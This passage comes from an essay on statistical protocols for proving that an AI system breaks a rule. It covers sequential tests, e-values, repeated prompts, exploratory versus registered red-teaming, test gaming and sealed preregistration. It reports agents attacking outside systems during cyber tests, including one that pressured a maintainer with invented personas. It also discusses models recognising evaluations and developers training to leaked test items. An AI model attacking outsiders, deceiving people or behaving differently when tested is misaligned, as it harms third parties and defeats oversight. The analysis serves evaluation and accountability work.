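4. If the score reaches 95 (0.95/0.01), the tester finds a breach.
5. If it falls to about 0.05 (0.05/0.99), the test ends without one.

If there are no violations, the score falls to the lower limit after 147 runs. One early violation delays that by 55 runs, to run 202. Four violations can't raise the score to 95, because 3⁴ is 81. Five violations can, if they all occur within the first 51 runs.

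On average, the test takes roughly 320 to 350 runs when the true rate is 1% or 3%. A fixed-length test with the same two error rates would need about 730. The test saves the most runs on systems whose true rates are far below or far above the limit, because their scores move quickly in one direction.

The method works less well between the two rates. A system that breaks the rule in 2% of runs is at double the permitted rate, yet Wald's test would catch it only about half the time. The tester could compare 1% with 2% instead, but the test would then take much longer. With the original two rates, a system that breaks the rule in about 1.8% of runs gives the score no tendency to rise or fall, and the test averages more than 600 runs with no upper limit. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests that medical trials rarely adopted the test because it has no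 such limit. The paper overstates the problem when it says that the test is bound to continue forever in such cases. The test will almost certainly end, but nobody can promise the parties a date. A breach protocol would have to set a maximum number of runs and specify what happens if the test reaches it.

### E-values: stop whenever you like

Wald's test ends when the score reaches a limit, but a tester may have to stop for other reasons, such as when the budget runs out or the developer withdraws the model. E-values measure evidence in a way that remains valid in those cases.

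An e-value is easiest to understand as the money a tester currently holds while betting against the claim that System X complies. The tester starts with $1. The money doubles after each violation and shrinks to 98/99 of its value, or about 99 cents on the dollar, after each clean run. If the true violation rate is exactly 1%, the bet is fair, since 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × 98/99 = 1. If the rate is lower, the tester loses money on average.

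Ville's inequality limits the chance of a large win by luck. If no bet favours the tester, the chance that $1 will ever grow to $100 is at most 1%, no matter how long the betting lasts or how the tester decides when to quit. So the tester can declare a breach at the 1% level if the e-value reaches 100, or at the 5% level if it reaches 20.

This freedom raises the number of violations needed to find a breach. In a test with exactly 1,000 runs, 19 violations are enough at the 1% level. The same 19 violations leave the bettor with about $25, and it takes 21 to pass $100. But the tester who has $25 after 1,000 runs may continue, which a fixed test's protocol forbids. Testers can also combine results, because *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) notes that the product of independent e-values is itself a valid e-value. If one laboratory ends with 10 and another with 12 on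 a fresh sample of requests, the combined e-value is 120, which supports a breach even though neither result does so alone.

The tester still has to register some things, including the definition of a violation and the source of the requests. The tester also has to fix the betting rule in advance, because a tester who could choose a bet after seeing the results would pick one that won.

Researchers have recently begun to apply these methods to AI. *E-valuator* (2025) uses e-values to check an AI agent's work step by step, and *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares how soon different betting methods let an evaluation stop.

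*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) is the closest work to a breach test. Its auditor tests the claim that a system performs acceptably on every group of inputs above a certain size, such as 5% of the total. The auditor chooses each case based on earlier answers and bets that it has found a weak spot. One bad group refutes the claim, so the auditor can search freely. In simulations, an auditor that already knew where the weakness was could prove it with about 15 to 25 cases.

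They also audited software that uses a language model to extract details such as housing problems from clinical notes. The software agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. With the acceptable level of agreement set at 83%, their auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories, and their best betting method needed fewer notes than tests with a sampling plan fixed in advance.

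The rate rule limits an average, and Zhou and colleagues say that arbitrary sampling can't test average performance. With e-values, the tester could choose when to stop but would still have to draw the requests at random.

Zhou and colleagues also tested the claim that the auditor's strategy will find a failure within a set number of cases. They proved that no method valid at every stopping point can do better than chance at rejecting this claim before the auditor has tested that many cases, so an early pass is very weak evidence. The reliability of a later pass still depends on the auditor's skill. In their simulations, auditors with weak fixed plans often passed systems that had a real failure.

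### Ten runs of one prompt

Everything so far assumes that the runs are independent. Ten runs of the same request usually aren't independent, because a model that answers the request once is more likely to answer it again.

In an extreme case, a model always gives prohibited help with some requests and never with others. If it does so for 1% of requests, it is at the limit and still complies. A tester draws 100 requests and runs each ten times, for 1,000 runs in all. Each request that gets prohibited help adds ten violations, so two such requests produce 20, which is over both the 5% threshold of 16 and the 1% threshold of 19. The chance of drawing at least two is 26%, so 26% of such systems would be wrongly found in violation, instead of the intended 0.7%.

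Most models fall between this case and full independence. To estimate how many independent runs would give the same precision, statisticians divide the actual number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m is the number of runs per prompt, and ρ measures how strongly runs on the same prompt agree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (always). With ten runs on each of 100 prompts, the 1,000 runs give the same precision as about 526 independent runs if ρ is 0.1, and about 182 if ρ is 0.5. If ρ is 0.5, matching the precision of 2,000 independent runs takes 11,000 runs, ten on each of 1,100 prompts.

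Repeating prompts also weakens sequential tests and tests that find no violations. In the extreme case, every run of a prompt gives the same result, so 300 clean runs on 30 prompts show only that the model fails on fewer than about 9.5% of requests, not 1%. Wald's test can declare a breach after ten runs in a row of a single bad prompt. If the tester runs each prompt ten times before moving to the next, the chance of declaring a breach for a system that fails on exactly 1% of requests rises from at most about 1% to 14%. E-values fail for the same reason, because one violation makes another more likely on the same prompt, and the next run is no longer a fair bet.

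*Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests whether AI models understand price charts, groups related answers into blocks and bets once per block. A breach tester could similarly count each prompt as one observation.

How closely runs agree depends on the task. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's work on statistical models for AI tests, gives an example. The models it examined scored about 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic questions. On the table problems, their results varied less when the same question was repeated, but more from one question to another. A tester therefore learns less from repeating a table problem than from repeating a logic question.

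Repeated runs are still useful for other purposes. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers who ran each task five times point out that an average score can't distinguish a system that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails unpredictably. Failures that recur on the same tasks are much easier for a developer to investigate. But for the rate rule, a new request nearly always adds more information than another run of an old one.

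System X's protocol avoids the problem by sending each request once. If the verdict is only about Annex A, drawing the requests at random from it also makes the runs independent, even if many of the 20,000 requests resemble each other. NIST similarly distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of questions like them. If the joint panel wrote all 20,000 requests from 100 templates, the annex might misrepresent the wider class, and no number of runs would reveal it. The parties should either agree that Annex A defines the class or have the panel collect requests from many separate sources.

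On those terms, the two blanks could read as follows:

| Item | Registered text |
|---|---|
| RUN COUNT | 2,000 requests, each sent once. |
| STOPPING RULE | The test ends after 2,000 requests or when the experts confirm the 32nd violation, whichever comes first. Only the registrar sees the running total. |

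## Does a fixed protocol miss what adaptive red-teaming finds?

With both blanks filled in, System X's protocol can measure how often the system gives prohibited help with the requests in Annex A, but it can't detect anything outside the annex. This hardly matters under the rate rule, because the parties have agreed that the annex represents the class. It matters much more under the absolute rule, since a system that copies itself to an outside server has broken that rule even if it did so in a situation nobody thought to test.

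### What a fixed list leaves out

Suppose a system copies itself in only one of 1,000 kinds of situation, but does so half the time in that situation. A protocol that samples 100 kinds of situation at random has a 90% chance of leaving out the dangerous one, and repeating each of the 100 a thousand times doesn't lower that chance. A red-teamer might notice in one log that the system had been comparing prices for rented servers, and design the next twenty tests around that.

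Sometimes nobody has thought of the type of behaviour beforehand. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for testing hacking skills. The institute made 122 runs with seven models. It had turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and left internet access on, as was then normal in its cyber tests. On July 28, its security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. They found that an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

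The agent's task was to find a hidden flag, and a tester who recorded only whether it succeeded would have missed the attack. Red-teamers didn't find it either. The institute found it because security staff were watching the network, and its researchers then reviewed the full set of runs. A fixed protocol could require both network monitoring and a review of every run.

Anthropic has described four other incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during hacking exercises. The company had not anticipated them in its pre-release tests. In particular, it had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted targets. It has since added one, but the next unexpected failure will presumably be of a different kind.

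A fixed protocol also makes no use of near misses. After the July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did in 500 runs, so it would have passed a fixed test of an absolute rule against such attacks. But when GPT-5.5 held back, its written reasoning mostly concerned practical obstacles, not harm or the limits of its task. An adaptive tester would remove those obstacles and try again, which is justified here even though written reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to why a model acts.

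Real attackers also watch how a system refuses, change their approach and share what works, so a list of prompts that the safeguards stopped in spring may be a poor guide to how well they hold in autumn. AISI calls current elicitation methods inconsistent and poorly transferable between models, so prompts and tools tuned for last year's model may understate what this year's model can do.

The AI Security Institute designed its testing tiers to fit rigorous testing into tight schedules, but the tiers also left testers some room to adapt. In the scheme it described before February 2025, if quick automated tests gave worrying results, testers would spend a week or two tailoring prompts and tools to the model and developing new attacks. Large jumps in capability would lead to several weeks of full expert red-teaming. The institute said it still had a long way to go before it could claim to get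 as much out of a model as a motivated attacker would.

A planned test that finds no violations is weak evidence that an AI system never breaks a rule. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues found no confirmed case of four models sabotaging safety research while working as coding assistants. But two of the models often refused to engage, and those refusals don't show whether the models would have sabotaged the work.

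### What a search can't show

Suppose a red-teamer reports six violations. Without a record of the failed attempts, nobody can tell whether that took 60 attempts or 60,000. Even with a complete record, six violations in 60 attempts wouldn't give the system's violation rate, because the red-teamer based each attempt on what had worked so far.

Selecting scenarios can greatly change the measured rate. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) had a model write 100 scenarios, telling it what kinds were likely to bring out the behaviour being tested. They then picked the ten in which GPT-6 Astra had most often attacked targets outside its task in early tests. In the reported runs, GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 26 of 50 attempts (52%) at those ten scenarios, compared with 29% of attempts overall. The researchers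 labelled the smaller set clearly. Publishing only the 52% would have nearly doubled the apparent rate without altering any records, and even the 29% comes from scenarios meant to be provocative.

Souly and colleagues made a bigger difference by adding one sentence to the instructions, "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope". The count on the ten scenarios fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. An accused developer would ask whether a competent operator would have left that sentence out.

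A determined search can also find failures that no ordinary user would reach. A red-teamer might need forty messages, each adjusted to the last reply, to get prohibited help from a system. That result counts under the absolute rule unless the agreement excludes such conditions, but it means little under the rate rule if people in the agreed class send one message and leave. If the forty messages amount to telling the system to copy itself, however, the developer will argue that the tester broke the rule by using the system as a tool.

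Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors follow a standard process but remain free to choose their methods and "adjust scope as issues emerge". They also want auditors to set the criteria themselves instead of checking ones the company has picked. A protocol provides that independence from the company if the auditor writes it. The flexibility in methods and scope is harder to reconcile with a fixed plan, but an auditor who finds a serious problem shouldn't ignore it just because the plan didn't mention it. The auditor can pursue the problem without waiting until they have seen the answer to decide what counts as proof.

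Vaccaro responds similarly to the worry that mandatory preregistration would discourage surprising discoveries. Researchers can report any surprising finding if they label it as exploratory, and it becomes much more credible if it holds up in a registered follow-up.

### Explore, freeze, confirm

The simplest way to get the benefit of both is to do one after the other:

1. The tester explores freely and keeps a record of every attempt.
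2. The tester registers the suspicion, the exact method, the grading rules and the threshold.
3. The tester draws fresh requests that played no part in the exploration, and runs the registered test once.
4. The verdict comes from the fresh requests alone. The tester attaches the exploratory log to the report.

For the rate rule, suppose the parties have divided the agreed class into 40 categories, such as phishing and password theft, and have agreed that the 1% limit applies to each category separately. The tester explores by sending 50 different requests in each category. Three of the phishing requests produce violations, a rate of 6%.

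If the tester had tried only phishing, this would be fairly strong evidence. A system that gives prohibited help with exactly 1% of phishing requests would produce three or more violations in 50 requests only 1.4% of the time. But the tester tried 40 categories. If the true rate is exactly 1% in all of them, at least one category will produce three or more violations 43% of the time.

The tester therefore freezes the method and sends 1,000 new phishing requests. At the 1% level, showing a breach requires at least 19 violations, so if there are 17, the test has not shown one.

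The three violations from the exploration should not count toward the verdict, because the tester chose to follow up phishing on the basis of those violations. At a true rate of 1%, a typical batch of 50 requests contains half a violation on average. Adding the three would make 20 in 1,050, which meets the threshold of 20 for a test of that length and would change the verdict. With three already counted, phishing needs only 17 violations in the new requests to reach that threshold. If the true rate is exactly 1%, that happens in 2.6% of tests, nearly four times the 0.7% risk of a false accusation with the new requests alone.

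Setting the exploratory runs aside costs very little. The 1,000 fresh requests would catch a true rate of 3% about 99% of the time.

One weakness of the method is that a tester can repeat the whole cycle until something is confirmed, so the registrar has to record every confirmatory test, not just the successful one. Another is that the developer may replace the model between exploration and confirmation.

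The tester has to freeze the grading as well as the prompts. Souly and colleagues rightly kept their ten early scenarios apart from the other 90, but they refined the grading instructions as they went and classified the stages of an attack by reading the logs after the runs. Both choices are sensible when researchers are studying a new behaviour. In a breach test, the tester would have to settle the stages and the grading instructions on the ten scenarios and keep them unchanged for the other 90.

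Confirmation has a different role for the absolute rule, because a system that really did copy itself to an outside server during the exploration has already broken the rule, even if it passes the second test.

### Registering the search instead of the prompts

Another option is to let the tester adapt throughout but register the limits of the search. For the absolute rule, the protocol might read:

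> Four testers with professional experience in computer security each spend 40 hours on System X, version 4.2. They may use any prompts, tools and scaffolds, but they may not instruct the system to copy itself or give it a program that does so. Software records every run. The search ends when the hours run out or the experts confirm a copy on an outside server.

The tester has to define the forbidden event first, then who takes part, how much time and access they get, and what they may not do. The record must be automatic, because people chasing a promising lead seldom write down what failed. AISI's checklist for elicitation experiments shows that much of this can be written down. It asks for a baseline and a pilot study, and the institute's researchers report negative results as well as positive ones.

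This protocol still gives no violation rate per request. It could give a success rate per search if several teams repeated the whole search independently. If three of ten teams produced a copy, the rate would be 30% for searches of that size. If none did, the parties could say only that, with 95% confidence, such a search succeeds less than about 26% of the time.

The main weakness is that a budget doesn't measure skill. Four weak testers will use up their 160 hours just as four good ones would, and then report that they found nothing. One remedy is to give the testers a second system with a planted fault, without telling them which system has it.

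When Anthropic looked for more incidents, it could check its scan against four it already knew about. It searched about 481 million records of its models' activity for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged records. The scan found all four known incidents and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but a scan that misses half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and the company knew about them when it designed the scan.

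Using the same token limit for every model can also make a test less thorough for some models than for others. Järviniemi and colleagues limited each run in their 100 scenarios to a million tokens. Claude Opus 4.8, which reasons at greater length than the others, hit that limit in 153 of 200 runs, compared with 6 of 500 for Claude Opus 5. Opus 4.8 tried to deliver malicious code in 8% of its runs, and the researchers think the figure could have been higher with a higher limit.

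### Writing the branches in advance

A protocol can also specify how the tester will respond to certain findings. For example, if System X tries and fails to open an account with a server company, the protocol might require the tester to give it a working account and make 50 more runs from that point. If no run gets that far, the test ends after 500 runs. With this kind of provision, testers would have followed up on the practical obstacles GPT-5.5 met.

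To write such a protocol, the tester lists the findings that would call for a response, sets a measurable trigger for each, states what happens if the trigger occurs, and names someone to judge whether it has. The numerical triggers in Vaccaro's template are a good model.

The AI Security Institute's tiers already had branches, but a "concerning or surprising" finding triggered them, which leaves a lot to the tester's judgment. The institute said it hoped eventually to define in advance which results would put a model over a capability threshold. A breach test would need such definitions from the start, and its statistical threshold would have to account for every branch that can end in a finding of breach.

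If a protocol runs its slower tests only on systems that the quick tests flag, it misses every breach the quick tests miss. If the quick tests flag 60% of the systems that break the rule, the other 40% never reach the slower tests. The institute called it an open question how well its lower tiers predict the results of the higher ones. The protocol could also run the slower tests on a random share of the systems that pass the quick ones, which would catch some of the missed breaches and let testers estimate how common they are.

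The larger weakness is that someone has to think of the branches in advance. A protocol for the institute's July test might have had one for an agent that broke out of its sandbox, the secure environment that isolates it from other systems. None of the agents tried to, because they used the internet access the institute had given them, and probably no one would have written a branch for imaginary colleagues pestering a volunteer programmer. A protocol can at least include a branch for unforeseen events, in which the tester saves the logs, informs the registrar and reports the event separately from the planned result.

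### Separate teams

The tester who discovers a suspicious pattern is a poor choice to confirm it, even if the method is fixed in advance, because they want to be right and know which borderline answers would support their suspicion. The parties can give the two jobs to different teams. The first team explores, then writes down what it suspects and how to test for it. The second team checks that description for loopholes, registers the protocol, and draws and runs fresh requests. The graders work for neither team, and the registrar keeps the first team's full log but doesn't show the second team the tallies.

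This costs more, and it can wrongly favour the developer. AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft", and the second team may follow the description exactly yet not get the behaviour, because the first team's sense of when to push and when to start again is difficult to write down. To reduce this risk, the first team can train the second on practice requests that neither will use in the confirmatory test.

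Two teams that work for the same government may also both hope for the result it wants. The institute and Anthropic, which have different interests, both investigated the Mythos 5 incident. Each published its own analysis, but the two organisations shared and discussed their findings as they went, according to Järviniemi and colleagues. The institute is also giving the logs to METR, which evaluates AI systems, for an independent review.

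### What was fixed before the Mythos 5 replays?

The institute's investigation began as exploration, since nobody had planned to find the attack, and the controlled part came later. Models on long tasks run out of room for the full record of their work, so the software periodically replaces it with a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code, edited it and restarted the task from there. Another model simulated the internet, so the replays put nobody at risk.

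The edits included up to 16 clarifications. One was that the maintainers were not permitted targets, and another was that the attack would have consequences for real people. For each of ten models, the researchers made 25 runs with no clarifications, 25 with two, and so on up to 16. Each run had a limit of 50 turns.

The table compares the results for Mythos 5 with the original test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the model's share of the runs in that test.

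| Conditions | Runs | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test, on the real internet | 43 | Any unsanctioned action affecting outsiders | 9 runs (21%) |
| Replay with all 16 clarifications | 25 | Carrying out, attempting or preparing an attack on the maintainer | 25 runs (100%) |
| The same, plus a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" | 25 | The same | 3 runs (12%) |
| 100 new simulated challenges, five runs each | 500 | An attempt to deliver malicious code to an outsider | 60% |

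These percentages measure different things. The replays started when the model was already about to attack, so 100% is not the chance that it would attack in a new task. The 100 challenges all imitated the kind of situation that had gone wrong. In Anthropic's simulation of a different Mythos 5 incident, the model took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

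Even the 9 of 43 is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would misbehave in that one test. According to the institute, incorrect instructions in some runs left the agent with no apparent way to solve the task within its limits. Some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so the runs weren't independent. The institute also stopped all related tests when it discovered the attack, which was right but means that when data collection ended depended on what was found.

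Järviniemi and colleagues had a systematic design, with equal numbers of runs at each level and the same turn limit for every model. They don't mention registering it, and they based several choices on what they had already seen. They wrote some of the clarifications in response to Mythos 5's explanations, for instance removing details it had cited as signs of a simulation. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the main replay results because it so often reasoned that it was in a simulation, and put its figures in an appendix. They also compiled a list of 15 invalid arguments from the models' answers and then counted how often each model used them. Mythos 5 used the most, but 14 of the 15 appeared in its answers, and a list drawn largely from one model's mistakes would tend to make that model look worst.

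The wording of a question changed one of the main findings. When the researchers asked whether an attack would harm a real person, six of seven models often said yes and attacked anyway when they resumed the task. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap between answer and action. The researchers reported both versions, but a tester who tried both and published only one could have chosen whether to report the problem in six models or three.

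The replays are good evidence about causes. Adding one section to the summary cut the number of attacking runs from 25 to 3, and chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large. The attack also recurred when the researchers returned to the same point, so it wasn't a fluke. The replays would fail as a confirmatory test of how often Mythos 5 attacks outsiders, because the researchers chose the starting point because of its result and shaped some of the conditions around the model's answers. The replays weren't meant to measure that rate. To measure it, the researchers could now register the 100-scenario test with new scenarios.

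### What one authentic event proves

If an absolute rule had prohibited attacking outsiders during tests, Mythos 5 would have broken it in July. To establish this, the institute would have needed the logs, the model's version and the traces left on GitHub, which hosts the project. It would not have needed replays, because the rule would have been broken even if every replay had been clean. The 60% figure doesn't affect that verdict either, because those runs involved nobody outside the laboratory, but it would matter a great deal in deciding what the developer should have to fix.

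Knowing that an event was real doesn't establish why the system acted as it did. On July 30, Anthropic said that in its own incidents, the models appeared to have believed the real targets were part of the exercise. After a longer investigation, it withdrew that explanation, found that the models had been biased towards seeing a simulation, and said it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements. A verdict under a rule that forbids the act itself doesn't depend on what the models believed. If the rule forbade only *knowing* attacks, the July evidence would probably not settle whether the models broke it.

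A single reassuring event is even weaker evidence. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model stopped attacking a system after identifying it as real. When researchers reran the task from points in the log, the model continued the attack in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

Testers will also find it harder to produce a real event on purpose. UK AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default in its cyber tests, and its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm however the model behaves. A system in such an environment can't reach an outside server, so the most a tester can see is a simulated version of the event on a dummy machine. The invented absolute rule, as worded, doesn't cover that. The parties would have to agree in advance whether a simulated event counts when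 the system had good reason to think the server was real, and whether it still counts if the system suspected a test.

Under the rate rule, one violation proves almost nothing. Even 9 violations in 43 runs would not be enough if the runs came from a single unusual task, but that result would be an excellent reason to register a protocol and draw 2,000 new requests.

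## Can a protocol be gamed by the tested party or faked by the tester?

A developer that knows the questions in a breach test can train its system to handle only those questions. A tester who has already seen the result can register the protocol afterwards and present the result as a prediction. Keeping the protocol secret makes it harder for the developer to cheat but easier for the tester, because outsiders can't check a document they can't read.

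### Cars built for the test

Car regulators have struggled for decades with manufacturers gaming their tests. Until 2017, when a replacement began to phase in, Europe measured carbon dioxide emissions from new cars using the New European Driving Cycle, a fixed sequence of speeds that each car drove on rollers in a laboratory. The fixed sequence made results comparable, but every manufacturer knew it in advance.

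*From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) compared official emissions figures with data on about 1.3 million cars from eight countries. On the road, the average new car emitted about 8% more than its official figure in 2001 and 39% more in 2017. Official emissions fell by 30% over those years, while estimated real emissions fell by only 10%.

Tietge and colleagues attribute most of the growing gap to manufacturers who tuned their cars to the test and used loopholes in its rules. For example, manufacturers supplied their own figures for air and tyre resistance, which determine how hard the rollers push back. Independent laboratories measured higher values. The air conditioning also stayed off during the test.

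Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that turned the full emissions controls on only during a test, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. According to the agency's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software detected a test from the car's speed, how long the engine had been running, the air pressure and the position of the steering wheel, which doesn't need to turn when a car is tested on rollers.

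Some Volkswagen cars had software that recognised the official emissions test, so that test couldn't expose it. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* recounts that regulators found the software after researchers at West Virginia University raised questions in 2014 about the cars' emissions in use. The EPA then added screening for such software to its inspections, and Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

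Europe had a similar problem with diesel cars. According to *Clean Mobility*, a set of questions and answers from the European Commission, cars that met the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre emitted an average of 700 to 800 in real driving. Since September 2017, new models have also had to pass a road test with portable instruments attached. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/646* (2016) dates the working group on that test to January 2011, more than six years before the requirement took effect. The road limit was also lenient at first. According to EUbusiness, new models could emit 168 milligrams per kilometre from 2017, and 120 from January 2020.

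The road test apparently worked, though people disagree about how well. TU Dresden (2025) used roadside sensors across Europe between 2013 and 2023 and concluded that the test finally brought diesel cars into line with the requirements. GreenFleet's *Majority of post-RDE Euro 6 cars still over-emitting, tests show* describes measurements in Edinburgh and Glasgow in October 2021, in which most of the diesels approved under the road test were much cleaner than older ones but still emitted too much.

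For carbon dioxide, regulators mainly replaced one laboratory cycle with a more realistic one. The new test was still fixed, and within a few years the gap between official and real-world emissions was growing again. Dornoff, Valverde Morales and Tietge (2024), in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, found a gap of 7.7% for cars registered in Germany in 2018 and 14.1% for those registered in 2022.

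### The same tricks with a language model

A model can learn a test's questions without anyone intending it. When a tester uses a developer's public service, the prompts reach the developer's servers in readable form, and some may end up in the next round of training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies of such leaks. Xu and colleagues (2024) found strong evidence of leaks in about half of 31 models, and Schaeffer and colleagues (2026) found that leaked questions raise scores more in larger models.

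Those studies concern tests of ability, where a leak makes a model look cleverer. In a breach test, a leak would make it look safer. Suppose System X gives prohibited help with 3% of the requests in Annex A. A test of 2,000 requests would produce about 60 violations, far above the threshold of 32. If the developer gets hold of half the annex and trains the system to refuse those requests, the rate falls to 1.5%, and the test catches the system only about 38% of the time. With 90% of the annex, the rate falls to 0.3% and the system passes easily, while the public can still get prohibited help with about 3% of new requests. (If the refusals carried over to new requests, the developer would have made the system safer, and nobody should complain.)

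A model may also notice that someone is testing it. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Joe Needham and colleagues, 2025) asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for people. More recently, GPT-6 Astra frequently suspected a simulation in the Mythos 5 replays.

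Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. Anthropic found that its models had been inclined to think they were in a simulation when they attacked real systems, so an accused developer could argue that an obviously artificial test provoked the violation. Whether recognising the test makes behaviour better or worse, the result is a poor guide to what the system does in ordinary use.

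The developer's own software could recognise the test instead, as Volkswagen's did by detecting that the steering wheel never moved. Two thousand requests for help with break-ins, all from one account and none with a follow-up question, would be about as easy to detect, and the developer could then tighten its filters for that account. The tester can make detection harder by spreading the requests over several weeks and many ordinary accounts, and mixing them with harmless ones. If the parties could agree on how to protect users' privacy, an independent party could grade a random sample of real conversations, which would be the closest equivalent of a road test.

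### Publishing the rule but not the questions

A developer can fairly expect to know what it must not do. The parties can publish the definition of the agreed class, the grading rules, some examples and the threshold, and seal only the requests.

The use of a joint panel to fill Annex A is a weakness in System X's protocol. If the developer's employees sit on the panel, the developer will know the test requests in advance, but if it has no say in them, it can later call them unfair. A reasonable compromise is for both sides to approve the definition and a few hundred published examples, then leave the 20,000 sealed requests to outside experts whom both sides accept. The developer would see the 2,000 requests used in the test afterwards, when it needs them for its defence, and the panel would then have to retire them.

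Published examples can also help to detect cheating. Suppose the panel writes 2,000 requests, publishes a random half, and seals the rest. Months later, the tester finds 5 violations among the 1,000 published requests and 30 among the 1,000 sealed ones. If the developer had treated both halves alike, a split at least this favourable to the published half would occur by chance about once in 90,000 tests.

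### Testing a model without showing it the questions

In August 2026, Google DeepMind and several partners tried a technical way to keep test questions from the developer. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside evaluators had tested a Gemini model without showing Google their prompts or receiving a copy of the model.

They used a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in its memory so that even its owner can't read it. The chips can also sign a hash of the software that the enclave is running. The procedure goes roughly like this:

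1. Both sides check the signed hash to confirm that the enclave is running the software they agreed on.
2. The developer sends in the model and the evaluator sends in the prompts, both encrypted.
3. Each side reviews the other's code, parts of which may be blacked out, and approves it.
4. The enclave runs the prompts and releases the results only to whoever the two sides have chosen.

AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, used prompts that the industry group MLCommons had held in reserve and that no model had processed. AVERI decrypted and graded the answers itself. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate set of prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. An earlier trial, run in 2024 by Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, had used only public material, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class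 AI model*.

Trask and colleagues wrote the technical report on the pilot. Most of them work for Google or for OpenMined, which makes the software. The report gives no safety scores, but it discloses weaknesses in the pilot. Some of Google's code was proprietary, so the evaluators couldn't inspect all of it. Google's services both signed and verified the enclave's report on the software it was running. The scheme assumes that the cloud company and the chip maker won't conspire against the user, and in this pilot the cloud company also owned the model.

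AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement, which is reasonable in a cooperative pilot. In a breach test against Google, however, the accused company would be running the infrastructure used to test it. Using a neutral cloud company and fully inspectable code would remove much of that problem. The developer would still know that a test was coming and could supply a copy of the model that behaves better than the public version. The tester would need proof that the weights in the enclave match those used in the public service, and the enclave would have to include any filters that the protocol covers.

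NIST, the US standards institute, uses a simpler arrangement in which it holds both the model and the questions. In the road map for its AI Technology Evaluation programme, NIST (2026) invites organisations to submit unpublished data and developers to submit models, then runs the tests in an isolated environment. The programme launched in July with three tests and results from one model. In its *FAQs*, NIST says the tests cover quantum dots, genomics and events in videos, and warns that scores may not carry over to new data or tasks.

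None of these is a test for prohibited behaviour, and Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* describes the programme as voluntary. A company that expected to fail a breach test would presumably not volunteer. But a treaty could require what NIST now requests, if developers trusted the host with their weights. A rival state's laboratory would struggle to earn that trust, so an enclave would be most useful there.

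### A tester who already knows the answer

A tester can fake a prediction by running the test before registering the prediction. This is much cheaper than running a drug trial in advance. If each request costs a cent, the System X test costs $20, so a tester could run fifty versions overnight for $1,000 and register the one that produced the most violations.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* points out that preregistration protects a study because the data don't exist when the researcher commits to a plan. But once a company has released a model, anyone with access can produce the data at any time.

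The lottery draw in System X's protocol limits the damage a tester can do by rehearsing the test, because the tester can't rehearse the exact sample. A tester who had run all 20,000 requests would know the likely verdict, but couldn't change it just by knowing it. Rehearsal does harm when the tester uses the results to choose something they control, such as the grading instructions or the system's settings. The fewer of these the tester chooses alone, the less they can gain from rehearsing.

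A tester can also register many protocols and reveal only one. The 2,000-request test has a 0.8% chance of producing a false accusation when the system is exactly at the limit. A tester who registers 100 such tests, each with its own random draw, has about a 55% chance of getting at least one false accusation. The tester can then publish only that result, with a genuine registration date.

### Sealing a protocol with a hash

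A tester can prove that a protocol existed by a certain date without showing it to anyone:

1. The tester puts the finished protocol and its annexes in one file and adds a long random number, so that nobody can guess the contents and check the guess.
2. A program calculates the file's hash. The common SHA-256 method produces 64 characters.
3. The tester sends only the hash to an independent timestamping authority, which adds the date and time and signs the result. A technical standard called RFC 3161 sets out the format.
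4. The tester runs the test.
5. The tester reveals the file. Anyone can recalculate the hash, compare it with the signed one and read the date.

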